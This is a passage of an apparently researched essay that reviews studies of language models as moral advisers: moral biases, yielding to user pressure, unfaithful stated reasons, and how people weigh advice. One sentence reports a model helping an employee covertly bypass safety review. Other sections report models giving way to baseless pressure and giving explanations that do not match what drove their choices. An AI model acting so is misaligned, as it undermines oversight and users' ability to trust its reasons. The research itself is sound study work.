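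The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated offences against care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. In US surveys, this pattern is typical of liberals. The gap was largest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models gave loyalty offences particularly low ratings. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty gap may exist because disloyal acts often involve telling the truth, and developers train models to be honest.

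Kirgis also concludes that for almost every company, larger and more capable models are further from the human average. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a principal component analysis, which here reduces the ratings of models and people to two coordinates that can be plotted. Recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models lie far from the human point on the plot, and smaller and older models lie closer. However, Kirgis does not fit a trend to these distances, and two coordinates leave out some of the differences between models. Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

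The two trends could both be real without contradicting each other. Moral Machine users strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. A tiny model that cannot follow the scenario will choose more or less at random, so all nine of its preferences will be near zero, far from people's. As models get better at reading the scenario, they can pick up these widely shared preferences, and the distance falls. Kirgis's one-sentence descriptions are easy to follow, and none of the models tested on them is nearly as small as Takemoto's smallest. The differences Kirgis found are therefore more likely to come from disagreement about how bad disloyalty is than from misunderstanding the descriptions.

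The human baselines also differed, with one study using website visitors from around the world and the other a representative sample of Americans. Model size is also not the same as capability, since a small model trained to reason can outperform a much larger one. A model's judgments about whom a car should spare could easily move closer to people's while its judgments about how wrong it is to mock one's employer move further away. Testing this would require putting both sets of questions to the same models.

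Some direct evidence suggests that reasoning can shift a model's verdicts on a particular moral issue. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, for advice 1,000 times on each of the two trolley cases. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never advised pushing the man off the footbridge. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time, and it refused to answer another 33.1% of the footbridge requests. Two models and two famous dilemmas cannot establish a trend, but a difference this large is hard to explain as chance.

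Results from the Moral Machine also depend on how researchers ask the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Takemoto used the same prompts for every model, which makes the comparison fairer, and expects that other prompts would change the numbers but not the direction of the results.

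### When the details change

People judge an act differently when the circumstances change, and an adviser should too. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much circumstances changed the judgments of 22 models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways: explicitly stating the benefit of breaking the rule, vividly describing the victims' suffering, or turning strangers into family or friends.

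In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. After the changes, nearly all the models broke it more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about the same size whether or not a model had been strict at the start.

People's judgments shifted about as much as the models' did, but for different reasons. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 when the text spelled out the benefit. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefit, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to suffering and closeness. An adviser that responds most strongly to the benefit may underestimate how much it matters to someone that the person in trouble is their sister.

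Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models and people shifted on the same dilemmas. GPT-4o mini matched people's original verdicts on 65% of the 20 dilemmas in the human survey, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched only 35% of the verdicts, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 and 0.61 for two of the three changes. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so these results are weak evidence for ranking individual models.

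Details that should make no difference can change a model's moral choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short unrelated story before each moral question, about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, for example. Three of the four models they tested with text were small (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B), and the fourth was GPT-4.1, from 2025. On difficult dilemmas, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

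Unpleasant stories also affected models' answers to questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. They lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 points. Most of that drop probably came from the extra text rather than its unpleasantness, since the effects of unpleasant and neutral stories on these questions differed by at most 9 points in any model. But when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's conduct, unpleasant stories raised its probability of calling an everyday act wrong by 53 points compared with neutral ones.

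Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some worse. The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, so these numbers probably overstate the problem for the models that most people consult. Shaw and colleagues did not give people the same test, but they cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls or the noise of a lawnmower changed how readily people helped others.

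In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, some verdicts flipped when the narrator changed. The rewriting could have caused this by altering the moral facts, but that is less likely because two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that every one preserved the original conflict.

### When the user pushes back

Someone who dislikes advice may argue with it. A good adviser would change its answer for a better argument, but not just because the person insisted. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models with pressure that contained no argument, telling them that experts, or most people, favoured the other answer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four Llama models, one from Mistral and two from Qwen, so none was at the frontier in 2026.

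Under strong pressure on factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones (40% of the time versus 32%). On moral questions, the two rates were almost the same, at 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan call this directional blindness, because the models yielded about as readily to pressure away from the benchmark's answer as to pressure towards it.

The models' initial answers cast serious doubt on that interpretation. Before any pressure, their moral answers matched the benchmark 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and GPT-4o's matched only 48.6% of the time. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, pressure towards a label should change its answers about as often as pressure away from it. Scores this low from a strong model may also point to a fault in the labels or in how the researchers turned the questions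 into two-option choices.

The readiness to yield does not depend on the labels, and it varied enormously. GPT-4o gave up its moral answer in roughly 13 to 15% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 10 to 12%, while GPT-4o mini did so in more than 60%. An average of 37% therefore describes hardly any of the models. Asking the models to reason first made them yield more often in both directions. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions made them yield less, but it also made them less likely to accept a correction. (Yielding to an outside opinion is a different problem from approving of whatever the user has already done.)

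### Biases stronger than people's

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger form of this bias in models. Its first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of the 22 cases were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow an assisted suicide. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so a general respect for rules cannot fully explain the result.

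The other nine cases set self-interest against the common good, for instance whether to save water during a drought. In these cases the models were more altruistic than people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a similar tendency in GPT-4o when they asked it about self-driving cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers. It consistently favoured others over the self, even when the personal stakes were high. An adviser with this tendency would recommend more self-sacrifice than people would choose for themselves, which some users might welcome and others might find unreasonable.

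In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias the human participants did not share. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, but also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, so rewording the question reverses its advice.

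Researchers therefore need both versions of a question to measure omission bias. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to each version. It recommends helping in 20% of its answers to one version and 80% to the other, or 50% overall, so it has a strong bias towards "no" but no preference for inaction. A researcher who asked only whether to leave the call would mistake the bias towards "no" for a preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues used reworded dilemmas and found both biases in the models. They found both again in a third study, of 491 people, which used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

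In their last study, they looked for the cause by comparing a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text with a version trained further to be a chatbot. Dolan reports that the chatbot version had both biases and the text-predicting version had neither. A third version, trained on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, at least in Llama 3.1. People who rate chatbot answers one at a time would have trouble noticing the bias towards "no", because each answer can look sensible until they compare it with the answer to the opposite question.

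Not every model shows omission bias. In the trolley problem, o1-mini recommended pulling the lever almost every time, although both biases favour answering "no". The problem is so well known that the model may have learned a standard answer to it, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas.

### Models newer than the studies

The newest models these studies name date from late 2025, and Cheung and colleagues used models from 2024, so none of the studies tests a model from late 2026. The studies also don't agree on a trend that could be extended to newer models. Takemoto found that release date made no difference after accounting for model size, but had barely two years of models to compare. Sauter and Schirmer found that recent closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond less to changed circumstances than their predecessors, while recent open models from Meta and DeepSeek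 respond more. In Kim and Flanigan's tests, models that did better on factual questions were no better at resisting misleading pressure on moral ones.

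## When the verdicts agree but the reasons do not

Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and would now rather stay at home. Two AI advisers both recommend going, one because of the promise and the other because the friend would struggle alone. On Friday the person learns that four other people are coming to help. Only the adviser that cited the friend's need should now accept a day at home. Someone who knew the verdicts but not the reasons could not have predicted this difference.

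An adviser's reasons help the user judge whether they will still agree on the next case, which will differ in some detail from past ones. Reasons also let the user challenge the advice. A user who thinks a promise lapses once nobody needs the promised help can say so, and the adviser can respond. Both benefits depend on the stated reasons being the ones that produced the verdict, which is often doubtful with language models.

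### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A language model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every factor that causally affected an output and correctly describes how those factors worked together. People's explanations often fail this standard too, because people can be sincerely wrong about why they chose something. But chatbot users usually have only one conversation to check an explanation against, whereas a surgeon's colleagues have years of shared experience.

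In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation of a model's answer by whether it predicts what the model does when the input changes, since nobody can look up the true cause. In their main example, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review, and the researchers traced this to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Users who cannot see such instructions are unlikely to guess that they influenced the answer.

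Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often a model's stated reason matches the one its choices suggest. They had four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version the options were drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each model's choices:

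log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, dᵢ is how much better A is than B on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the inferred driver of the decision.

The equation predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named was the inferred driver only 61% of the time. Many mismatches were close calls. The named and inferred drivers differed in 42% of cases when two attributes contributed about equally, compared with 11% when one clearly dominated. In 314 cases where they differed, the researchers removed each attribute in turn. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36% of the time. The named attribute therefore often mattered, but less than the inferred driver. *Can Revealed Preferences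 Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly reports that preferences inferred from models' choices described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

Most of these experiments were not about morality, but moral reasons show similar problems. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas of the Moral Machine type and classified each reason as consequentialist (appealing to outcomes) or deontological. Consequentialist reasons exceeded deontological ones by 5 percentage points when models reasoned before deciding, and by 23 points when they decided first and explained afterwards. The reasons models gave beforehand were also more closely related to how often they saved the larger group.

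Someone who asks an adviser for a verdict first and the reasons afterwards may get a less informative explanation. Models that reasoned before deciding also saved the larger group more often, so the reasons given before and after a verdict explain partly different choices.

Extended reasoning can also change the moral theory a model cites without changing its verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families with extended reasoning on and off. The verdict changed in 1 to 9% of scenarios, and in every family the ethical framework the model named changed more often than the verdict. For GPT-5.5, the verdict changed in 6% of scenarios and the framework in 11%. A user who relies on the named framework to predict the model's verdict in the next case could therefore make a different prediction depending on whether extended reasoning was on.

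Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, arguing that models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. They sorted more than 600 responses from 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers associated with lower stages.

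Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so two people at the same stage can disagree about whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. This makes the mismatch with actions hard to interpret. The uniformity of the scores is more informative. Because models scored almost the same on all six dilemmas, their lofty vocabulary gives a user few clues about how they will decide a particular case.

Sometimes a model may have no stable priority to report. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether five models' choices between moral violations fitted a consistent ranking of principles. They did in 36 of 60 sets of cases. In one set, changing which option came first almost completely reversed the ranking.

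Stated reasons still have some value. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the models' reasons almost never included an attribute that the researchers had chosen to be irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. A user can also run a rough version of the researchers' test by changing the fact an adviser cites and asking again in a new conversation. If the adviser calls a promise decisive but gives the same verdict when the promise is removed, something else is probably enough to produce that verdict.

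### Comparing the reasons of people and models

Machidon and colleagues, in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons people and models give for their moral verdicts. They did not claim that those reasons caused the verdicts. They took 500 items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, 100 in each of five areas: everyday wrongdoing, excuses for not doing a duty, claims about what someone deserves, comparisons of well-being, and character traits. They picked items that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or wording. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models.

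The three frontier models matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89% of items. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. By this measure the models look much like another annotator, although a majority is easier to match than an individual.

For everyday wrongdoing, annotators and models also ticked one or more of ten principles that explained why the act was wrong. The list included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, gratitude and respect. The researchers compared the ticks using Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of principles that both sides ticked by the number that at least one side ticked:

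J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a person ticks harm and promise-keeping, and a model ticks harm and respect, they share one of the three principles ticked between them, so the overlap is 0.33. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

For these everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 among people, and 0.69 among frontier models. Machidon and colleagues also compared reasons in two other areas. For excuses, people and models chose one main description of the excuse and also ticked principles if they identified a moral issue. For claims about desert, they chose a single reason.

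| Reasons compared | People with people | People with models | Frontier models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main description of the excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason for a claim about desert (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models often reach people's verdicts on different moral grounds. The overlap of 0.35 between people's and models' reasons supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the annotators reached only 0.42 with each other. Most of the distance from a perfect score is therefore ordinary human disagreement about reasons. On all four measures, people and models scored 83 to 89% as high as people did with each other. If the standard is how far people share each other's reasons,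 the models fall modestly short.

Jaccard overlap also penalises long lists, so a model that habitually ticks more boxes will score lower for that alone. If a person ticks only harm and a model ticks harm, respect and justice, the overlap is 0.33, although the model ticked the person's only reason. The column comparing people with models includes the open models, so it does not show how close the frontier models are to people.

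The direction of the differences better supports the researchers' conclusion, because random disagreement would not lead models so consistently to the same reasons. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers that the car is stolen. All three annotators and all seven models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, people's most common description was "irrelevant", at 38%, while frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

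That gap may partly reflect how models filled in the form. Stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll, but the form allowed only one description. Choosing "morally wrong" doesn't necessarily mean that a model treated the theft as relevant to the toll. That choice is harder to justify in another item, where someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All the annotators labeled this reason irrelevant, but several models labeled it morally wrong.

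The difference over promises looks more like one of moral priorities. For excuses, people ticked promise-keeping more often than any other principle, with 27% of their ticks. Models chose it far less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. In the example of the friend who is moving house, an adviser that gives most weight to harm would probably drop its objection once other helpers turned up, while a person who cares about the promise would still object. Machidon and colleagues did not test altered cases like this, so the prediction is only an inference from the boxes the models ticked.

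Agreement on verdicts was also a poor guide to which model gave more humanlike reasons. Claude matched the majority verdict on 88.9% of items and Gemini on 88.7%, but Gemini's reasons were distributed quite differently from people's, while Claude's were much closer.

Because frontier models overlap strongly, a user who doubts one model's reasoning and consults another will often get similar reasons, and may mistake them for independent confirmation. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also found that models draw on a narrow range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while the same ten made up 35.2% of those in people's explanations. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a crowd of different people will mention more values than a few models answering repeatedly.

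How narrow the models' reasons look also depends on how researchers ask for them. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list everything a good analysis should cover in 100 cases, chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most to add there. Considerations that only the models listed still outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. A user who gets one or two stock reasons in a short reply can therefore often get more by asking.

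Machidon and colleagues' comparison also relies on human judgements from only five people, all with a broadly Central European background, so one annotator's habits could noticeably shift the results. A more varied group would probably agree less about reasons, and the models' differences from people would then look more like the differences among people. The finding that matching verdicts can come with different reasons seems reliable, but the size of the gap between models and people, relative to the gaps among people, is much less certain.

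### Whether users want an adviser that shares their reasons

Park and colleagues tested whether these differences matter to the people who ask for advice. Their 121 participants, from the US and the UK, completed the values questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. The researchers used the questionnaire scores to infer which option each participant favoured.

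Each participant saw replies from three AI advisers, which the researchers had built from that person's scores. In the dilemma about a friend's birthday party and a work presentation, the advisers worked like this for someone who puts benevolence above achievement:

- The fully aligned adviser recommended the party because the friend had always been supportive and needed company.
- The decision-aligned adviser also recommended the party, but because handling several commitments well builds a strong reputation.
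- The reason-aligned adviser recommended staying at home, because an exhausted guest cannot be warm or attentive and the friendship would be better served another day.

After each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They picked the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The reason-aligned adviser's lead over each of the others is unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser who offers an alternative but argues from values they hold.

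A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser whose verdict they liked. The fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who wanted that option had two advisers to choose between, while those who wanted the other option had one. If the questionnaire had identified participants' preferred option 60% of the time, the expected split across the three advisers would be 30%, 30% and 40%. The actual split was 31%, 29% and 40%.

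Participants may have ignored the reasons, though the match does not prove it. It also seems plausible that a value questionnaire would be right only about 60% of the time. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the values people endorse match their decisions in specific situations only to a limited extent. Park and colleagues note that their measure may not capture what participants would decide.

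The sample makes wrong guesses more likely. In the questionnaire, 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success and power, so in half of the dilemmas the reason-aligned adviser usually recommended the more self-interested option to them. In one of these dilemmas, a pianist's friend pays other performers at charity events but expects the pianist to play for free. A person can value benevolence highly and still think the pianist should charge. In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues found a stronger preference for the reason-aligned adviser in this half of the dilemmas.

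Participants' own explanations also fit the simpler account. Of the 95 the researchers analysed, 31 said that the preferred adviser matched the participant's thinking, values or choices. Ten of these came from people who preferred the reason-aligned adviser, which was supposed to recommend against their choice. Some of these people may have meant that they shared its values, so this is weak evidence.

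The fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers gave identical verdicts, so comparing them is the fairest test of whether people care about reasons. Participants chose the fully aligned adviser only 1.9 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they may not have noticed much difference between the advisers' reasons. Separate annotators compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option and rated how distinct the reasons were at 3.02 out of 5 on average. The study therefore gives no good evidence that people prefer an adviser that shares their reasons, and only weak evidence that they have no such preference.

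Participants then chose among the same advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to a friend or screening job applicants, without seeing what any of them would recommend. The reason-aligned adviser lost its lead, and no adviser was reliably ahead. The gap between the reason-aligned and fully aligned advisers shifted by 12.9 points in favour of the fully aligned one. Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it has a larger role. The change would also make sense if people had earlier chosen by verdict, since they now had no verdicts to compare.

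The clearest result is that participants were less willing to use any adviser when it had a larger role. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time for consulting, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting. The drafting figure is not strictly comparable with the other two because the tasks were different. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so comparing them is fairer, but participants answered both questions on the same screen, which may have prompted them to contrast the two. Participants who saw larger differences in importance among their values refused more often to consult an adviser or use its draft. For drafting, refusals rose from 16% in the third of participants who saw the smallest differences to 41% in the third who saw the largest.

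All these figures describe which adviser people picked. Park and colleagues did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind, so a participant could have chosen the reason-aligned adviser in the birthday dilemma, liked its argument for staying at home, and still gone to the party.

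## How a person combines advice with their own judgement

To find out whether advice changes anyone's mind, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it. They usually ask each person for an answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Psychologists call this design the judge–adviser system, and most research on advice-taking uses it, according to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*.

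### Weight of advice and switch rate

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gave 30 undergraduates 15 questions about historical dates, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. In a second round, the students saw each question again, next to their own answer and one from another student, and could revise theirs. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. Yaniv then calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

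weight of advice = (f − i) / (a − i),

where i is the first answer, a is the advice and f is the final answer. A student who first guesses 1905, reads another student's guess of 1830 and settles on 1880 has moved 25 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.33. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. The advice came from students much like them, so weighting both answers equally would have been a sensible default. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already named this tendency egocentric discounting. Yaniv attributes it to people knowing the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. Consistent with this explanation, students who knew more about the events discounted the advice more. An AI adviser usually gives its reasons, often at length, so people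 may discount its advice less than these students discounted a bare number. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people who saw recommendations from two AI advisers put a combined weight of 0.65 on them and 0.35 on their own first forecast.

Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first answer. A morally misaligned adviser will often recommend something far from what people think, so they might give its advice little weight because of that distance, without noticing the adviser's values.

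The distance effect also means that the average weight on advice depends on how it is calculated. Suppose someone moves 5 units towards advice that is 10 away, and 10 units towards advice that is 100 away. The two weights are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. A pooled regression, the method used for the forecasting weights, gives large gaps more influence and would put the weight at about 0.1.

Many moral choices allow no compromise between the options, such as which patient should receive a kidney. For these choices, researchers use the switch rate, the share of cases of initial disagreement in which the person changes to the adviser's option. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction and distinguishes it from the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the advice. An adviser that always agreed with the person's initial answer could have an agreement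 fraction of 100% without influencing any decision. The switch rate leaves out cases of initial agreement, but this loses little information because people rarely abandon an answer that the adviser shares. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), they did so in 6 of 375 cases.

The switch rate does not measure changes in confidence. If someone was sure about choosing the younger patient and is now torn, but still chooses that patient, they are counted as unaffected by the advice.

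### Asking twice or comparing two groups

A before-and-after design shows how people who have already settled on an answer respond to advice. Comparing advised people with a group who get no advice shows how much the advice changes the decisions a population makes. The two designs can give different results, partly because people change their answers even without advice.

In a larger study of more than 400 people, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) also found the instability that Boerstler and colleagues had seen in repeated kidney choices. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Mistaken clicks probably explain little of this, because when a pop-up window in one of the earlier studies asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite work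 in which 8 to 20% of people reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

Researchers can mistake this instability for influence. For example, a person might pick the younger patient 85% of the time and have an adviser that recommends the younger patient. If they happen to pick the older patient first, the researcher records a disagreement. If they then answered afresh and ignored the advice, they would pick the younger patient 85% of the time, and the adviser would seem to have a switch rate of 85%. In practice the error is much smaller, because people remember what they said a minute ago. But it makes advisers that share a person's usual view seem more influential than they are, which is a problem for any study of value similarity. Researchers could measure the error with a control group that answers twice without advice.

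Comparing advised people with a separate unadvised group should cancel out random changes, which affect both groups alike. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such a group to infer how often people accept advice. If 60% of unadvised people choose the AI's option and 70% of advised people do, advice has raised the share by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, which gives an acceptance rate of 25%. This is a net figure, so it would be the same if advice pulled 15% of people towards the option and drove 5% away. The researchers also counted any movement away from the advice as zero, which biases the average upwards. Even useless advice would appear to work, because only chance differences in its favour would count.

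Asking people for their own answer first can also change how they use advice. In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment on medical images, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that participants who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, however, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found that people guessing ages from photographs tended to adjust away from the advice when they saw it first, so fewer of them ended up close to it.

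The quality of the advice may explain part of the difference. In the photograph studies, people's guesses moved away from the advice when it was a typical guess. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* reports that bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20, influenced people more if they saw it before making their own guess than if they guessed first. Someone who asks a chatbot before making up their mind also sees the advice first, so a before-and-after experiment could understate how far poor advice would move them.

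### How many decisions an adviser changes

In a choice between two options, an adviser wins a decision only if the person disagrees at first and then switches. The share of decisions changed is therefore

P(changed) = P(disagree) × P(switch | disagree),

or the share of cases in disagreement times the switch rate. Take two advisers with invented numbers. One has values similar to the person's, disagrees in 20% of cases and wins 30% of those, so it changes 6% of decisions. The other has different values, disagrees in 60% of cases and wins only 15% of those, but it changes 9%. People resist the dissimilar adviser twice as strongly and still end up following it into more changed decisions. Its switch rate would have to fall below 10% before it changed fewer than the similar one.

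Real data on factual questions follow this pattern. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) asked 596 people to predict whether a speed dater wanted a second date, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone in a photograph was over 21. Everyone answered both before and after seeing a machine's advice. The machines were equally accurate overall but made mistakes on different questions.

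| Where the machine made mistakes | Initial disagreement | Switch rate | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people usually do | 25.6% | 43% | 11.1% |
| At random | 44.3% | 31% | 13.7% |
| Where people usually don't | 56.8% | 26% | 15.0% |

The machine least like people had the lowest switch rate but changed the most decisions. Ranking the machines by switch rate alone would have given the opposite order to ranking them by how many decisions they changed.

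The difference in switch rates does not prove that people prefer advice from a similar machine. A machine with humanlike errors usually gives the majority's answer, so it contradicts people mainly on questions where many of them are unsure. But one with unusual errors also contradicts them on easy questions, where anyone would be reluctant to switch. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between questions, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect. The same problem would arise with moral advice if an adviser with similar values disagreed with a person mainly about choices the person found almost evenly balanced.

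### How ability can carry bias

People have good reason to give more weight to a more capable adviser. But if its values differ from theirs, giving it more weight also lets those differences influence their decisions more. A simple model illustrates this with invented numbers, which are not estimates for any real AI system.

Someone is deciding how many hours a week to spend caring for an ailing father. The target, t, is the number they would choose with full information and their own values. On a standard view of forecasts that Yaniv describes, each answer is the truth (here, t) plus a constant bias plus random error. The person has no bias and an error variance of 4, so they typically miss the target by about two hours. The adviser has an error variance of v, and its values add a bias of b hours to every recommendation. The person does not know about this bias.

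If the errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error, as far as the person can tell, is

w = 4 / (4 + v).

The final answer contains w times the adviser's bias, so the expected squared error is

4(1 − w)² + w²v + w²b² = 4v / (4 + v) + w²b².

With b = 1 and v = 4, the adviser is as error-prone as the person, so the person gives the advice a weight of 0.5. They take on half an hour of bias, and their total squared error is 2.25, compared with 4 without advice. If a better adviser with the same values reduces v to 1, the weight rises to 0.8 and the bias passed on to 0.8 hours, but total squared error falls to 1.44. The better adviser therefore brings the person closer to what they would want while also moving them further towards the adviser's values.

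That trade is a good one only while the bias is small.

| Bias b (hours) | Total error, less able adviser (v = 4) | Total error, abler adviser (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 6.56 |

At a bias of two hours, the abler adviser is already the worse one to consult, because the person relies on it so heavily. Advice is worse than no advice if b² is greater than 4 + v. The abler adviser's advice therefore becomes harmful at a smaller bias, above about 2.2 hours (b² = 5), compared with about 2.8 hours (b² = 8) for the less able one.

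The model assumes that the person judges the adviser's ability correctly and weighs the advice accordingly. Yaniv's students gave advice much less weight than the model assumes. At their average weight of 0.27, the person would take on only 0.27 hours of the abler adviser's one-hour bias, but total error would be 2.28 instead of 1.44. The model also makes the generous assumption that the person's and adviser's errors are independent. If they rely on the same wrong idea of the father's condition, combining their answers will not correct it.

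Squared error on one decision also understates the effect a shared bias can have across many decisions. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large population, but if a million people consult the same adviser, their judgements shift by an average of 0.8 hours in the same direction.

A person who knows the bias exactly can subtract an hour from the advice and keep the weight of 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.80. Someone who suspects a bias of about an hour but doesn't know its direction should treat it as extra error. This adds 1 to the adviser's variance, so the weight falls to 0.67 and the total error to 1.33. Refusing the advice altogether would raise the error to 4, so in this example overreacting to the adviser's values adds far more error than overlooking them.

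### Whether people correct for a biased adviser

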